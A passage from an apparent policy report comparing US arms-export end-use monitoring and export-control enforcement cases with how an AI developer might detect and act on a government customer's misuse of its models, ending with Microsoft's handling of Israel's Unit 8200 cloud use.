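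Pentagon staff at US embassies do most of Golden Sentry's checking. They also manage arms sales to the host country and deal with its armed forces every day. OpenAI's embedded engineers have the same double role, and it seems to cause the same problem in both cases. In the Government Accountability Office's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a Pentagon official says embassy staff might not tell the State Department about badly secured night-vision devices, for fear of disrupting relations with the buyer.

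### What the buyer promises

The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *End Use Monitoring*, a chapter of its manual on arms sales, sets out what a buyer must accept before it receives anything. The buyer agrees to:

- use the weapons only for their intended purpose;
- obtain written US consent before passing them to anyone else;
- protect them about as well as the United States would;
- let US representatives observe how it uses them, and give those representatives the information they need.

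Since late November 1999, US agreements to sell military equipment have had to state that the United States may verify credible reports of unauthorised use. OpenAI's published terms contain no similar right.

These promises still leave room for argument about which purposes are permitted. If an agreement doesn't specify any, the buyer may use the weapons for the purposes listed in the Arms Export Control Act, which include internal security and legitimate self-defence. In one case GAO describes, DSCA reported that a buyer might be using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes, but State decided that this was not a violation because the sale agreement had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use. Even a government with an explicit right to inspect could therefore fail to enforce limits that are vaguely worded, much as OpenAI might lose an argument about whether one search counts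 as "tracking".

### Routine and enhanced monitoring

How closely Golden Sentry staff check a weapon depends mainly on what would happen if it fell into the wrong hands.

| | Routine monitoring | Enhanced monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Everything not on the enhanced list | Listed items, such as Javelin and Stinger missiles and portable night-vision devices |
| Minimum frequency | One check per country each quarter | Every item once a year |
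| Method | Staff note what they see during other work | Staff count items by serial number and inspect the storage site |

For most enhanced items, US military inspectors must certify the buyer's storage site before delivery. They can require the buyer to repair a fence or replace a lock first. The military also sends the weapons' serial numbers to a central database before shipping them, so embassy staff have a list to check against.

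Routine monitoring is much looser. During one visit that GAO attended, embassy staff watched mechanics service US-supplied helicopters, then recorded on a form that they had seen no violation. But casual observation sometimes reveals possible violations. In another country, an official noticed vehicle markings suggesting that the buyer had moved the vehicles to an unauthorised unit.

Annual counts under enhanced monitoring have revealed missing night-vision devices. One official told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers and, if a seal was broken, inspected the missile for tampering.

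The manual gives three main dangers that justify enhanced monitoring: an adversary could learn a critical technology, compromise US encryption, or obtain a weapon that is easy to carry and hide. All three dangers come from someone other than the buyer. A buyer that stored its bombs securely but dropped them on a market would cause none of them.

DSCA also sends its own teams to check both the buyer and the embassy staff. It publishes a two-year schedule of these visits and rates the results from "outstanding" to "unsatisfactory". Ninety days before a visit, it names the items it wants to see. The inspectors who re-measured pollution in Gujarat, by contrast, came without warning. Advance notice matters less when inspectors are counting missiles, because a buyer that has lost one can't easily produce another with the same serial number. But an office that was misusing an AI model could stop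 for the week of the visit.

If DSCA suspects a particular violation, its director can order a separate investigation at short notice. Intelligence reports can prompt one.

### Blue Lantern's results

Blue Lantern staff can check a sale before the State Department grants the licence, after the licence but before shipment, or after the goods arrive. They confirm that the foreign buyer exists, ordered the goods, and is following US rules on their use.

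In the 2025 fiscal year, the latest reported, the State Department began more than 390 checks in 82 countries and closed more than 350. It judged 27% of the closed cases unfavourable, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the department's report by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The year before, more than a third were unfavourable, according to the firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*.

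The leading reasons in 2025 were:

- refusal to cooperate (55 cases);
- damaging information about a foreign party, or doubts about its reliability (29);
- no confirmation that the party had ordered or received the goods (20);
- no confirmation that the party existed (9);
- no secure storage (5).

The State Department uses a watch list of about 295,000 names to pick out sales for possible checks, so the checked sales are probably riskier than average. None of these leading reasons is a finding that someone used a weapon for a forbidden purpose. The 27% figure therefore doesn't show that buyers misuse 27% of exported weapons.

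After an unfavourable check, the State Department can deny the licence, remove the suspect party from it, add names to the watch list, or refer the case to the office that penalises exporters. It doesn't have to prove misuse first. A buyer that won't answer questions fails the check, so buyers have a reason to answer.

### What happens after a Golden Sentry violation

The formal penalty for a government buyer is severe. If the President or Congress determines that the buyer has substantially violated its agreement, it can't receive more US weapons until the President finds that the violation has stopped and accepts assurances that it won't happen again.

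By February 2025, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency had recorded 158 possible violations, most of them reported to the State Department since 2019. Over roughly the same period, the State Department reported three violations to Congress. Many of the other incidents may have been minor, but the department could not show the Government Accountability Office that it had assessed most of them against the legal test for reporting.

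GAO found that 23 of the 53 open cases had reached State more than three years earlier. Of the 105 closed cases, 43 had no recorded finding. In one case, an adversary had obtained an anti-tank missile. The tracker listed the case as closed, but the official responsible told GAO he had never investigated it.

GAO also closely examined 12 incidents, each in a different country. While State was supposed to be investigating them, US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those 12 buyers. GAO picked the incidents to show a variety of problems, so they don't represent all buyers, and there may have been good reasons for the sales. Still, an open investigation seems to do little to slow sales to an important customer.

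The State Department sometimes acts on violations. After it confirmed that one buyer had transferred US equipment without permission, it paused security assistance and redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there.

### Counting weapons in Ukraine

War makes it difficult just to count the weapons. The US embassy in Kyiv closed when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, and American staff could not resume even limited inventories inside Ukraine until that October.

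The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) examined whether the Pentagon had followed its own rules for $1.699 billion of enhanced-monitoring items in Ukraine. As of 2 June 2023, inventories were overdue for items worth $1.005 billion, or 59% of the total. The inspector general found that inventories were late because the Pentagon had too few staff at the transit hubs and in Ukraine, and those in Ukraine could not travel freely. The Pentagon also had no procedure for monitoring in a war zone until December 2022, and nobody was properly checking the database for errors.

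Weapons overdue for inventory were not necessarily missing. An uncounted Javelin may be in the right depot, or a soldier may have fired it at a tank. The inspector general did not examine whether anyone had diverted weapons.

The Pentagon's remedy was partly to let Ukraine count the weapons itself, under December 2022 rules that allow a buyer in a war zone to submit its own inventories, including barcode scans. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that the share of overdue items had fallen from 60% to 12% by May 2024, although the total supplied had grown to $2.61 billion. The inspector general credited both Ukraine's reports and better work by American staff. Of the weapons that other countries had passed on to Ukraine, 30% still had no inventory data.

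The paperwork is now much better, but some of it relies on the customer's own counts. The database marks items counted this way "Observed by Partner Nation."

Ukraine's loss reports show how much self-reporting depends on regular requests. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Accountability of Lost or Destroyed Defense Articles* (2024), 99.4% of the items that Ukraine had reported lost or destroyed by July 2023 were night-vision devices. The Americans then began to require quarterly reports, and Ukraine started to report Javelin missiles and their launch units too. By late November, the reported losses totaled $62.2 million. Final reports arrived an average of 301 days after a loss, about ten times the permitted delay. Until then, American staff could not tell whether an item had been lost or destroyed.

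The Pentagon also struggled to track weapons in Israel, as it had in Ukraine. Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025) reports an inspector general's finding that the Pentagon had records for only 44% of enhanced-monitoring items in Israel in November 2024, down from 69% before the war in Gaza. The Dayton Daily News specifies that the 44% refers to items available for inspection. Tracking therefore got worse when Israel was probably using the weapons most. The auditors cited staff shortages and wartime conditions.

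### How Saudi Arabia and the UAE used weapons in Yemen

Even a complete inventory would not have shown how buyers used their weapons in Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition began fighting the Houthi movement in 2015. The UN estimated that the coalition had carried out about 23,000 airstrikes by August 2021, killing or injuring more than 18,000 civilians. From fiscal year 2015 to 2021, the Pentagon administered at least $54.6 billion in military support to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), mostly weapons and related services.

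GAO's *Yemen* (2022) examined what US officials had done to find out whether these two buyers had misused American weapons. It drew on government records and interviews with officials in Washington and both countries. The US government had indications that American weapons might have been used in strikes that harmed civilians. But the embassy staff responsible for monitoring had filed no reports of unauthorised use in Yemen, and the State Department could not show that it had investigated any possible misuse.

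DSCA officials said that neither routine nor enhanced monitoring is meant to show whether or how a buyer used its weapons in Yemen. The office that managed most of the sales to Saudi Arabia did not track such use, and generally did not consider past use when it prepared new sales. Central Command officials did not know how their colleagues could obtain the information. Pentagon officials also said that the buyers are sovereign countries and don't always share this information.

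The State Department rejected GAO's overall conclusion. WTOP's *No sign US tracked if its aid was used in Yemen attacks* (2022) reports that State's comptroller, Jeffrey Mounts, said the department had supplied documents showing oversight of attacks that harmed civilians. GAO replied that the documents did not change its view. State did follow the news and classified reports, and it paused two munitions sales to Saudi Arabia over concern about civilian harm, but these steps are different from investigating whether a particular strike broke the sale agreement.

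American officials did investigate allegations about who had the weapons. They looked into whether the UAE had given armoured vehicles to groups in Yemen without permission, and whether Saudi Arabia had lost control of two anti-tank missiles after dropping them from the air.

A question about use is harder to answer, partly because neither department's policy defined misuse. Officials in both told GAO that harming civilians would not necessarily qualify. That is reasonable, because the law of war does not forbid every strike that kills civilians. To judge whether a strike was lawful, an investigator would need to know what the pilot was aiming at and what the commander knew beforehand, and Saudi Arabia held that information.

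The coalition had its own investigators, so the customer was in effect investigating itself and choosing which results to publish. By March 2021 they had completed 219 investigations and presented 48 of them at press briefings. They held the coalition responsible for civilian casualties in eight. A UN expert group was concerned that the investigators kept blaming "technical error" while the coalition did not appear to change how it operated.

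In August 2023, the State Department introduced a procedure for reports of civilian harm. Officials first establish whether a US weapon was involved, assess possible violations, and then decide how to respond. The Pentagon has been slower, and was still reviewing its guidance on civilian harm in February 2026. GAO recommended that the Pentagon clarify how staff should report misuse in Yemen, and still lists that recommendation as open.

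### Where a model differs from a missile

The Pentagon is allowed to have OpenAI's models, so the question for a developer is mostly how the customer uses them, which is the kind of question that went unanswered in Yemen. OpenAI could confirm that every approved server was running the approved version and still not know about the search of Ohio phones.

Rules about who may use the model are an exception. OpenAI's exclusion of the NSA resembles a ban on transferring weapons, and US officials did investigate suspected breaches of that kind of rule in Yemen. OpenAI could check compliance against a list of accounts, without learning what anyone had asked the model to do.

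Serial numbers would be of little use even for checking who has a model, because model files, unlike missiles, can be copied, and a customer that holds them can leave the original where the inspector expects it. Weapons monitors face a similar problem, because Blue Lantern also covers technical data, which can also be copied, according to the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls' report on the programme for fiscal year 2017. Copying is less of a worry if OpenAI runs the servers, as it says it does for the Pentagon, than if a partner or the customer holds the files.

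Using a model can create a more detailed record than firing a missile does. A log can show which account asked for the home addresses, when, and in what words. American officials had nothing so precise about Saudi airstrikes, but outsiders could help them because anyone nearby can see a bombed building. News reports and social media alerted DSCA or State to 12 of the 158 possible violations in the tracker. Outside investigators could identify the probable missile in the Minab school strike, but they had no similar way to tell whether Claude had helped to select the target. People whose phones appear in a secret search would probably never know about it.

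The biggest difference is that the US government has more power over arms buyers than an AI developer has over the Pentagon. The government can withhold future weapons, spare parts and training from a buyer that obstructs its checks. A developer can threaten to withdraw its model, but the Pentagon has several others and has already excluded one supplier after a dispute over terms.

The Pentagon also has power over what a developer's staff may say. An American officer who can't get into a foreign depot can report that to Washington without asking the buyer, but an OpenAI engineer who sees something suspicious on a classified network may need the Pentagon's permission to tell OpenAI's chief executive. The State Department rarely confronts even buyers that depend on it, so we should expect a developer to be more reluctant still to confront the Pentagon.

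### What a developer could borrow

AI developers could copy some features of weapons monitoring that don't depend on serial numbers or the power of a state. The most useful is probably setting conditions before delivery. A buyer must promise access before it receives any weapons, and most enhanced items can't be delivered until inspectors approve the storage site. OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement first and left the technical safeguards for later talks. It would have had more bargaining power if it had settled them before signing.

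Risk tiers would also work for a usage policy if the developer based them on what each office does. Golden Sentry instead gives most attention to technology that would be dangerous if anyone but the buyer got hold of it. Staff who use ChatGPT to fill out travel forms need little checking, while an office that buys Americans' location data needs a lot, even if both use the same model.

Government customers would take less offense at a developer's questions if checks were scheduled. Michael would have found it harder to fault Anthropic for asking about a military operation if the contract had required the Pentagon to answer such questions every quarter. Ukraine's loss reports suggest that a regular deadline also produces fuller answers. The developer would still need some checks without notice, because a customer could easily pause its misuse of software before a scheduled check.

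A contract could also set out the consequences of breaking its terms or refusing to cooperate. If the Pentagon withheld logs it had promised, OpenAI could then limit its service without first proving what an analyst intended. Arms exporters' experience suggests that the contract should also specify who must act and by when. The State Department's guidance sets no deadlines for investigating a violation. When GAO asked one official in March 2025 about a case that had been open since 2020, in which a military vehicle had allegedly reached a terrorist organisation, he could not remember it.

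## What do export licences and compliance cases show about proving misuse?

Embassy staff count missiles to check on the buyer, but export law also puts duties on the seller. The seller must look into suspicious orders and refuse to ship without a good explanation. When the United States punishes a seller, it usually proves what the company shipped, who received it and what the company's employees knew, mostly from the company's own records. The government rarely has to prove what the buyer did with the goods.

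### How a licence condition works

The State Department licenses exports of weapons, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, such as machines for making computer chips.

Before the State Department approves exports of the more sensitive weapons, the buyer and the end user sign a certificate that names the item, the user and the country. Like buyers in government-run sales, they promise not to pass the item on without written approval. BIS requires similar end-user statements for some sales.

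The licence covers only the sale described in the application, and the government can attach conditions, such as confining a machine to one factory, forbidding military work, or requiring the exporter to report after delivery. The exporter must keep records of the sale for at least five years and produce them if the government asks.

Anyone who breaks a condition of an export licence also breaks the law. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* quotes the rule, which forbids conduct contrary to any "order, license or authorization" issued under the export regulations. A Pentagon official who ignored a clause in OpenAI's contract would usually breach only the contract.

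### What counts as knowledge

An exporter may normally rely on what its customer says. Under BIS guidance, it must investigate once it sees a "red flag", a sign that something may be wrong. It must then ask about the end use and reconsider the sale. If the customer can explain the problem, the sale may go ahead. Otherwise the exporter should drop the sale, or send the facts to BIS and wait.

An exporter that ships anyway may be found to have had "knowledge" of a violation even if it wasn't certain of one. BIS's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* quotes the export rules' definition of knowledge, which includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will arise. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's "conscious disregard" of known facts or "willful avoidance" of facts.

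The definition doesn't specify how high the probability must be. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard, but its 2018 order still used the older wording. US law against foreign bribery has had the same test since 1988, according to an article from NYU. Under that law, the test catches companies that pay bribes through agents and avoid asking where the money goes.

The guidance also tells exporters not to "self-blind". A company that instructs its sales staff not to discuss end uses, for example, is not protected by its ignorance, and BIS would usually penalise it more harshly for the instruction. One employee's knowledge can count as the company's, although Export Law Blog points out that the rules don't specify when.

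### The Ohio fault under the export standard

These rules do not govern the Pentagon's use of OpenAI's models inside the United States, but a contract could adopt the same standard. Some of the published red flags resemble things an embedded engineer might see.

| Red flag for an exporter | Equivalent for an embedded engineer |
|---|---|
| The buyer is reluctant to explain the end use | The office won't say whose phones are in the file |
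| The buyer declines routine installation or training | The office installs the tool itself, on a network the engineer can't reach |
| A customer wants service on an item that someone has altered for a more advanced, restricted use | Another contractor has connected the tool to a database of US addresses, and the office wants the engineer to fix the errors |

The first two signs would be of little use on a classified network. An exporter can treat a customer's secrecy as unusual, but offices on these networks routinely refuse to explain their work and keep outsiders away from live data. The request for service is a better sign because an engineer working there would see the alteration while doing the job.

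The report that the tool mishandled Ohio addresses probably would not prove knowledge by itself, since a foreign agent may live in Ohio. But it would be a red flag, so OpenAI would have to ask about it. If the office refused to answer and similar reports followed from Michigan and Texas, OpenAI could hardly deny that it was aware of a high probability of misuse.

The developer would then have to stop helping. The law firm Davis Polk describes General Prohibition 10, a rule that forbids anyone to finance or service an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Under an equivalent clause, the engineer could not keep repairing the address tool while managers considered what to do.

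The export standard would also make it harder for OpenAI to deliberately avoid learning about misuse. A rule from the first day that engineers may see only invented data probably wouldn't count as deliberate ignorance under the Supreme Court's test. In its stricter guidance, BIS condemns a policy of avoiding bad news even if no particular suspicion prompted it. OpenAI could answer that secrecy law required the restriction, and it would often be right.

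### ZTE: payroll records exposed a broken promise

In March 2017 the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE admitted 380 export violations. It had used American equipment to build networks in Iran and had shipped equipment to North Korea. The penalties totalled $1.19 billion; ZTE paid $892 million, and the rest was suspended. BIS also imposed a seven-year denial order, which cuts a company off from US exports, but suspended it as long as ZTE told the truth and committed no new violations.

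ZTE had worked hard to hide its business in Iran. In early 2016 a team of employees destroyed or altered records, and each member signed a secrecy agreement with a penalty of about $150,000 for breaking it. ZTE also gave false information to its own outside lawyers, who passed it to investigators without knowing it was false.

The settlement collapsed over staff discipline. ZTE had told the US government that it had punished, or would punish, 39 employees involved in the violations. In February 2018 BIS asked for their current jobs, pay and bonuses. ZTE then admitted that it had not sent the promised letters of reprimand before BIS asked. All but one of the employees concerned had received their 2016 bonuses.

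ZTE asked for time to find out why this had happened. BIS refused and called ZTE's reasons "red herrings" because a false statement was a violation regardless of motive. Motive would matter under OpenAI's March language, and a payroll record could not prove what an analyst intended.

BIS activated the denial order in April 2018, and ZTE announced within weeks that its major operations had stopped. President Trump then told the Commerce Department to get the company back into business, against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials (Thompson Hine, 2018). The penalty was apparently too severe for the government to keep in place.

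ZTE had to accept close supervision instead. Under BIS's *Superseding Settlement Agreement*, it paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, and replaced its boards and senior leadership. It also accepted a "special compliance coordinator" for ten years, on these terms:

- BIS chooses the coordinator and can remove them, but ZTE pays for the coordinator and a staff of at least six.
- The coordinator has access to all personnel, records, systems and facilities related to export compliance.
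- The coordinator reports equally to ZTE's leaders and to BIS, and ZTE may not retaliate.
- ZTE may not hire the coordinator or the staff until five years after the order ends.

That August the U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) announced that it had chosen Roscoe Howard, a former US attorney. These terms address most of the conflicts an embedded engineer faces, because the company under inspection can't choose the inspector, end the posting or offer a job as a reward. ZTE agreed to them because it could not operate without American parts, but OpenAI lacks that leverage over the Pentagon, which can operate without it.

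### Cadence: staff on the campus knew

The case closest to an embedded engineer's involves Cadence Design Systems, a Californian maker of chip-design tools. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break export controls by supplying China's National University of Defense Technology. The university had been on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted buyers, since February 2015. US officials believed the university had used American components in supercomputers that simulated nuclear explosions.

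The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes at least 59 exports through a customer called Central South CAD Center, an alias for the university. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary installed equipment on the university's campus. Staff who worked there knew the customer had links to the Chinese military.

Cadence's export control officer had warned staff on the day the university was listed, but some employees in China hid the customer's identity from the compliance department. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, and to use the alias in English, because the subject was "too sensitive". In 2019 an employee had a colleague recall a weekly email and resend it without a reference to the Chinese army. Staff who sold to the customer earned commissions.

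Cadence had well-placed staff who knew the relevant facts, yet it took more than five years to end the relationship. Paying staff for sales probably made them less willing to speak up. The attempts to hide the customer's identity later helped prove the case, because someone who emailed about which name to use can't easily claim they didn't know who the customer was.

Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties after credits. Prosecutors took only 20% off the maximum criminal fine because the company had not reported itself and had cooperated only in part.

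Proving the violation did not require showing what the university designed with the tools, because any unlicensed sale to it was illegal. Similarly, a breach of OpenAI's exclusion of the NSA depends only on who the users are.

### RTX: a contractor that reported itself

Defence contractors break licence conditions too. In August 2024 the U.S. Department of State (2024) announced a settlement with RTX, the parent company of the missile maker Raytheon, covering 750 violations. In some, the company breached the conditions of its export authorisations. In others, employees took controlled data abroad, to countries including China, Iran, Lebanon and Russia (Defense One, 2024).

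One RTX employee repeatedly visited Lebanon with a laptop that held technical information on three missiles, according to Breaking Defense. US officials examined copies of the files and concluded that the unauthorised export had harmed national security. RTX agreed to a $200 million penalty, but could spend half of it to improve its compliance. It also had to accept an outside compliance officer.

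RTX had disclosed all the violations voluntarily. Companies do this because the government then punishes them less. Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* reports that the German company Bosch avoided prosecution in 2026 after it cooperated and agreed to pay $36 million over exports to Huawei. A Pentagon office that had misused a model would have no such reason to report it to OpenAI.

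Two months after the State Department settlement, Raytheon resolved separate criminal cases. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Raytheon Company to Pay Over $950M in Connection with Defective Pricing* says that the company had bribed a Qatari officer and left the payments out of its export licence applications. It had to accept an independent monitor for three years. In a related civil settlement over inflated prices, a former employee who had sued on the government's behalf received $4.2 million. The law that rewarded her covers fraud against the government, so it would not reward an engineer for reporting that the government had broken OpenAI's rules.

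### Applied Materials: an honest mistake was no defence

In September 2020 BIS told Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, that it needed a licence to send certain machines to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. BIS cited an "unacceptable risk" that the machines would end up in military use. It did not have to show that SMIC had misused any machine it already owned.

Applied Materials sought licences, but also sped up a plan to build the machines partly in Massachusetts, finish them in South Korea and ship them to SMIC from there. Its trade specialists believed this made the machines Korean under export law. They had borrowed the idea from customs law, but the export rules contain no such test. BIS counted 54 illegal shipments and two attempted ones.

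BIS accepted that Applied Materials had misunderstood the rules but still found it liable. In February 2026 the company agreed to pay $252.5 million, the legal maximum of twice the value of the machines. The order also requires two audits and suspends a three-year denial of export privileges. According to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026), the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without action. BIS (2026) said that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer worked at Applied Materials.

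Internal documents showed that the company was in a hurry because it estimated that losing all of SMIC's business would cost it more than $1 billion a year, which was more than even the maximum fine. The day after BIS's letter, a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on the Korean plan. The suspended denial order is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine, because about 90% of the company's revenue came from overseas.

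The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block whenever a shipment passed their mistaken checklist. OpenAI's safety stack could fail in the same way if the company allowed lawyer-approved exceptions. The log would show each override as properly authorised, and an auditor who shared the lawyers' reading of the contract would find nothing wrong.

Other cases followed in 2026. *BAE Systems fined $36m over 104 US arms export violations* (Overton, 2026) reports that violations by BAE's American arm included unauthorised transfers of sensitive military data to China. *Extreme Networks accepts DOJ "near-miss" non-prosecution agreement for alleged sanctions violations* (Appel, 2026) describes penalties of more than $2.5 million for a company that allegedly failed to make adequate checks. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* finds that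 penalties are rising while the government does less to train exporters.

### Could a developer's directors be liable?

Shareholders can sue a company's directors for failing to oversee its compliance with the law. OpenAI's main operating company and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's courts largely decide what duties their directors have.

The duty comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company accused of paying doctors for referrals. The Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about possible lawbreaking. Under *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), they are liable only if they made no real effort to set up such a system, or set one up and then consciously ignored it. Either way, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. Carelessness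 isn't enough, and judges dismiss most of these claims before trial.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose contaminated products had been linked to three deaths. They alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety, and that warnings known to managers never reached the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream.

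The Court of Chancery applied that reasoning to Boeing in 2021. The complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety before the first 737 MAX crash, and that the directors treated the crash mainly as a public relations problem afterward. The judge also relied on a director's public statements that exaggerated how closely the board monitored safety. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing. Neither the Boeing case nor *Marchand* reached a trial on whether the directors acted in bad faith.

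A board that publicly sets a red line but receives no reports about it would be in a somewhat similar position. If OpenAI's directors had never asked what its engineers in the Pentagon reported, a shareholder's lawyer would certainly quote the company's promise of "additional assurance" against them.

But the lawyer would probably still lose if the customer had breached only the usage policy. Oversight claims usually depend on the company itself having broken the law, and a supplier does not break the law just because a customer breaks its rules. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers. One weakness of the claim was that the shareholders had not identified a law the company itself had broken.

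OpenAI's directors would face more risk if the surveillance was illegal and OpenAI's staff had knowingly helped with it. They would also face more risk if the company had misled investors about its safeguards, which can be unlawful even if the Pentagon breaks no rules. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million after the Securities and Exchange Commission charged it with misleading investors about the safety of the 737 MAX.

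Directors without clearances have a partial excuse, because they may not hear the details of a breach. They could still ask for unclassified facts, such as whether anyone reads the alerts and whether every engineer has a cleared person to report to. Delaware law requires only a good-faith effort, so a short quarterly report to the board would probably defeat a claim that the directors had no oversight system, even if the reports missed every breach. Lawsuits like these may persuade boards to ask about red lines, but they do little to protect the people whose phones are in the file.

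### Who can demand the Pentagon's records?

BIS could expose ZTE because it had the power to ask for bonus records and punish a false answer. OpenAI could negotiate a right to see the analyst's assignment, but it could not fine an official who withheld the document or prosecute one who lied about it. If the Pentagon gave OpenAI a false answer, the company could normally do no more than bring a contract dispute.

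OpenAI could still copy the lower standard of proof that BIS used with SMIC. Its contract could let it suspend one office's access over an unexplained red flag, without first proving what an analyst intended. This would help with the Ohio reports, because the office would have to explain them to keep its access. It would work only if the Pentagon agreed to the clause and allowed OpenAI to use it.

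OpenAI would also be complaining to the same government it was accusing, which controls OpenAI employees' clearances and much of the company's access to military work, and can restrict its exports. ZTE's coordinator, by contrast, could report problems to BIS, which had power over ZTE and did not answer to it. The Pentagon's inspector general and congressional committees can demand the records, but neither has a duty to enforce a private company's usage policy.

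## What happened when suppliers learned that governments had broken their terms?

Technology companies have sometimes cut off a government for breaking their terms, even though they had no more power than OpenAI to demand the government's records. The best-documented cases involve cloud storage and tools for breaking into phones. In most of these cases, the supplier acted only after someone else had produced evidence of the violation.

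### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the NSA. It kept data on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft (2025) confirmed that its standard terms forbid customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

Microsoft ran the data centres, so it could tell how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using and which services it had bought. But the company promises not to read what its customers store, and it couldn't see what the ministry did on its own servers or on other companies' clouds.

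Microsoft's engineers were much closer to the work. According to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, the ministry bought 19,000 hours of engineering support for $10 million between October 2023 and June 2024, about the full-time work of a dozen people. Dozens of army units had bought a service in which Microsoft's experts become "an integral part" of the customer's team.

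In late 2021 Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. A dedicated team of Microsoft engineers, some of whom had served in Unit 8200, then began to build the unit a separate area inside Azure. An internal Microsoft document quoted in +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* described the team's contact with the unit as "daily".

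The unit was not supposed to tell Microsoft exactly what it was storing. But one Israeli intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily guess, because they heard that the unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio. Microsoft says it never knew that anyone was using its services to collect civilians' phone calls. An embedded engineer who hears about faulty Ohio addresses would have to make a similar guess about what the customer was doing.

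Microsoft first investigated after employees and the public raised concerns about its work for the Israeli military. It interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. In May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken its terms, or that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Israeli outlet Local Call published a joint investigation based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. They reported that Unit 8200 had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls to Azure. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the material to plan airstrikes in Gaza. The documents suggested that 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were on servers in the Netherlands, though the reporters could not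 tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

The Institute for Human Rights and Business argues in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) that the first review missed this because the staff who knew most told the investigators least. The reviewers may also have asked the wrong question. Their published findings focus on whether Microsoft's technology had harmed people in Gaza, and an engineer could honestly have said no while knowing about a large archive of audio files. The August article gave the second review something specific to look for.

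Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for that review. The investigators read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the ministry's files. They found evidence that supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Dutch storage and AI services. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. The announcement came 50 days after the article and more than three years after the engineers had started work.

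Smith acknowledged that the reporters' sources had information that Microsoft could not access. A supplier can tell from storage bills that a customer is keeping an enormous amount of data, but not whose voices are on the recordings. Microsoft suspended the services anyway, and gave the ministry a chance to show that it had kept to the terms. In effect, Microsoft did what an American exporter would have to do about a red flag, and required the customer to explain it. The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* relays a Guardian report that Microsoft privately told Israeli officials the unit had violated its terms, though Microsoft's public statements are more cautious.

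The suspension seems to have done Unit 8200 little harm. According to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*, up to 8,000 terabytes of data left the Dutch data centre soon after the August article, possibly for Amazon's cloud. ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft disables cloud services for Israeli intel unit, citing surveillance misuse* reports that Israeli officials later said the unit had backed up its data before Microsoft acted and lost nothing. Microsoft had publicly announced its second review on 15 August, which gave the unit almost six weeks to move its data before the suspension.

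Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, was leaving after an investigation into the subsidiary's work with the ministry. Headquarters suspected that local managers had not been open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left, and Microsoft put its French subsidiary in charge. Globes expected the ministry to renew its contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026, because defence units had already moved much of their work to Amazon and Google.

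In its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft says the factual findings have not changed. It is reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States, and has given staff a way to report misuse anonymously. The clearance review suggests that secrecy rules may have kept some staff from speaking openly to headquarters, but Microsoft has not said whether they did.

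### Paragon and Italy

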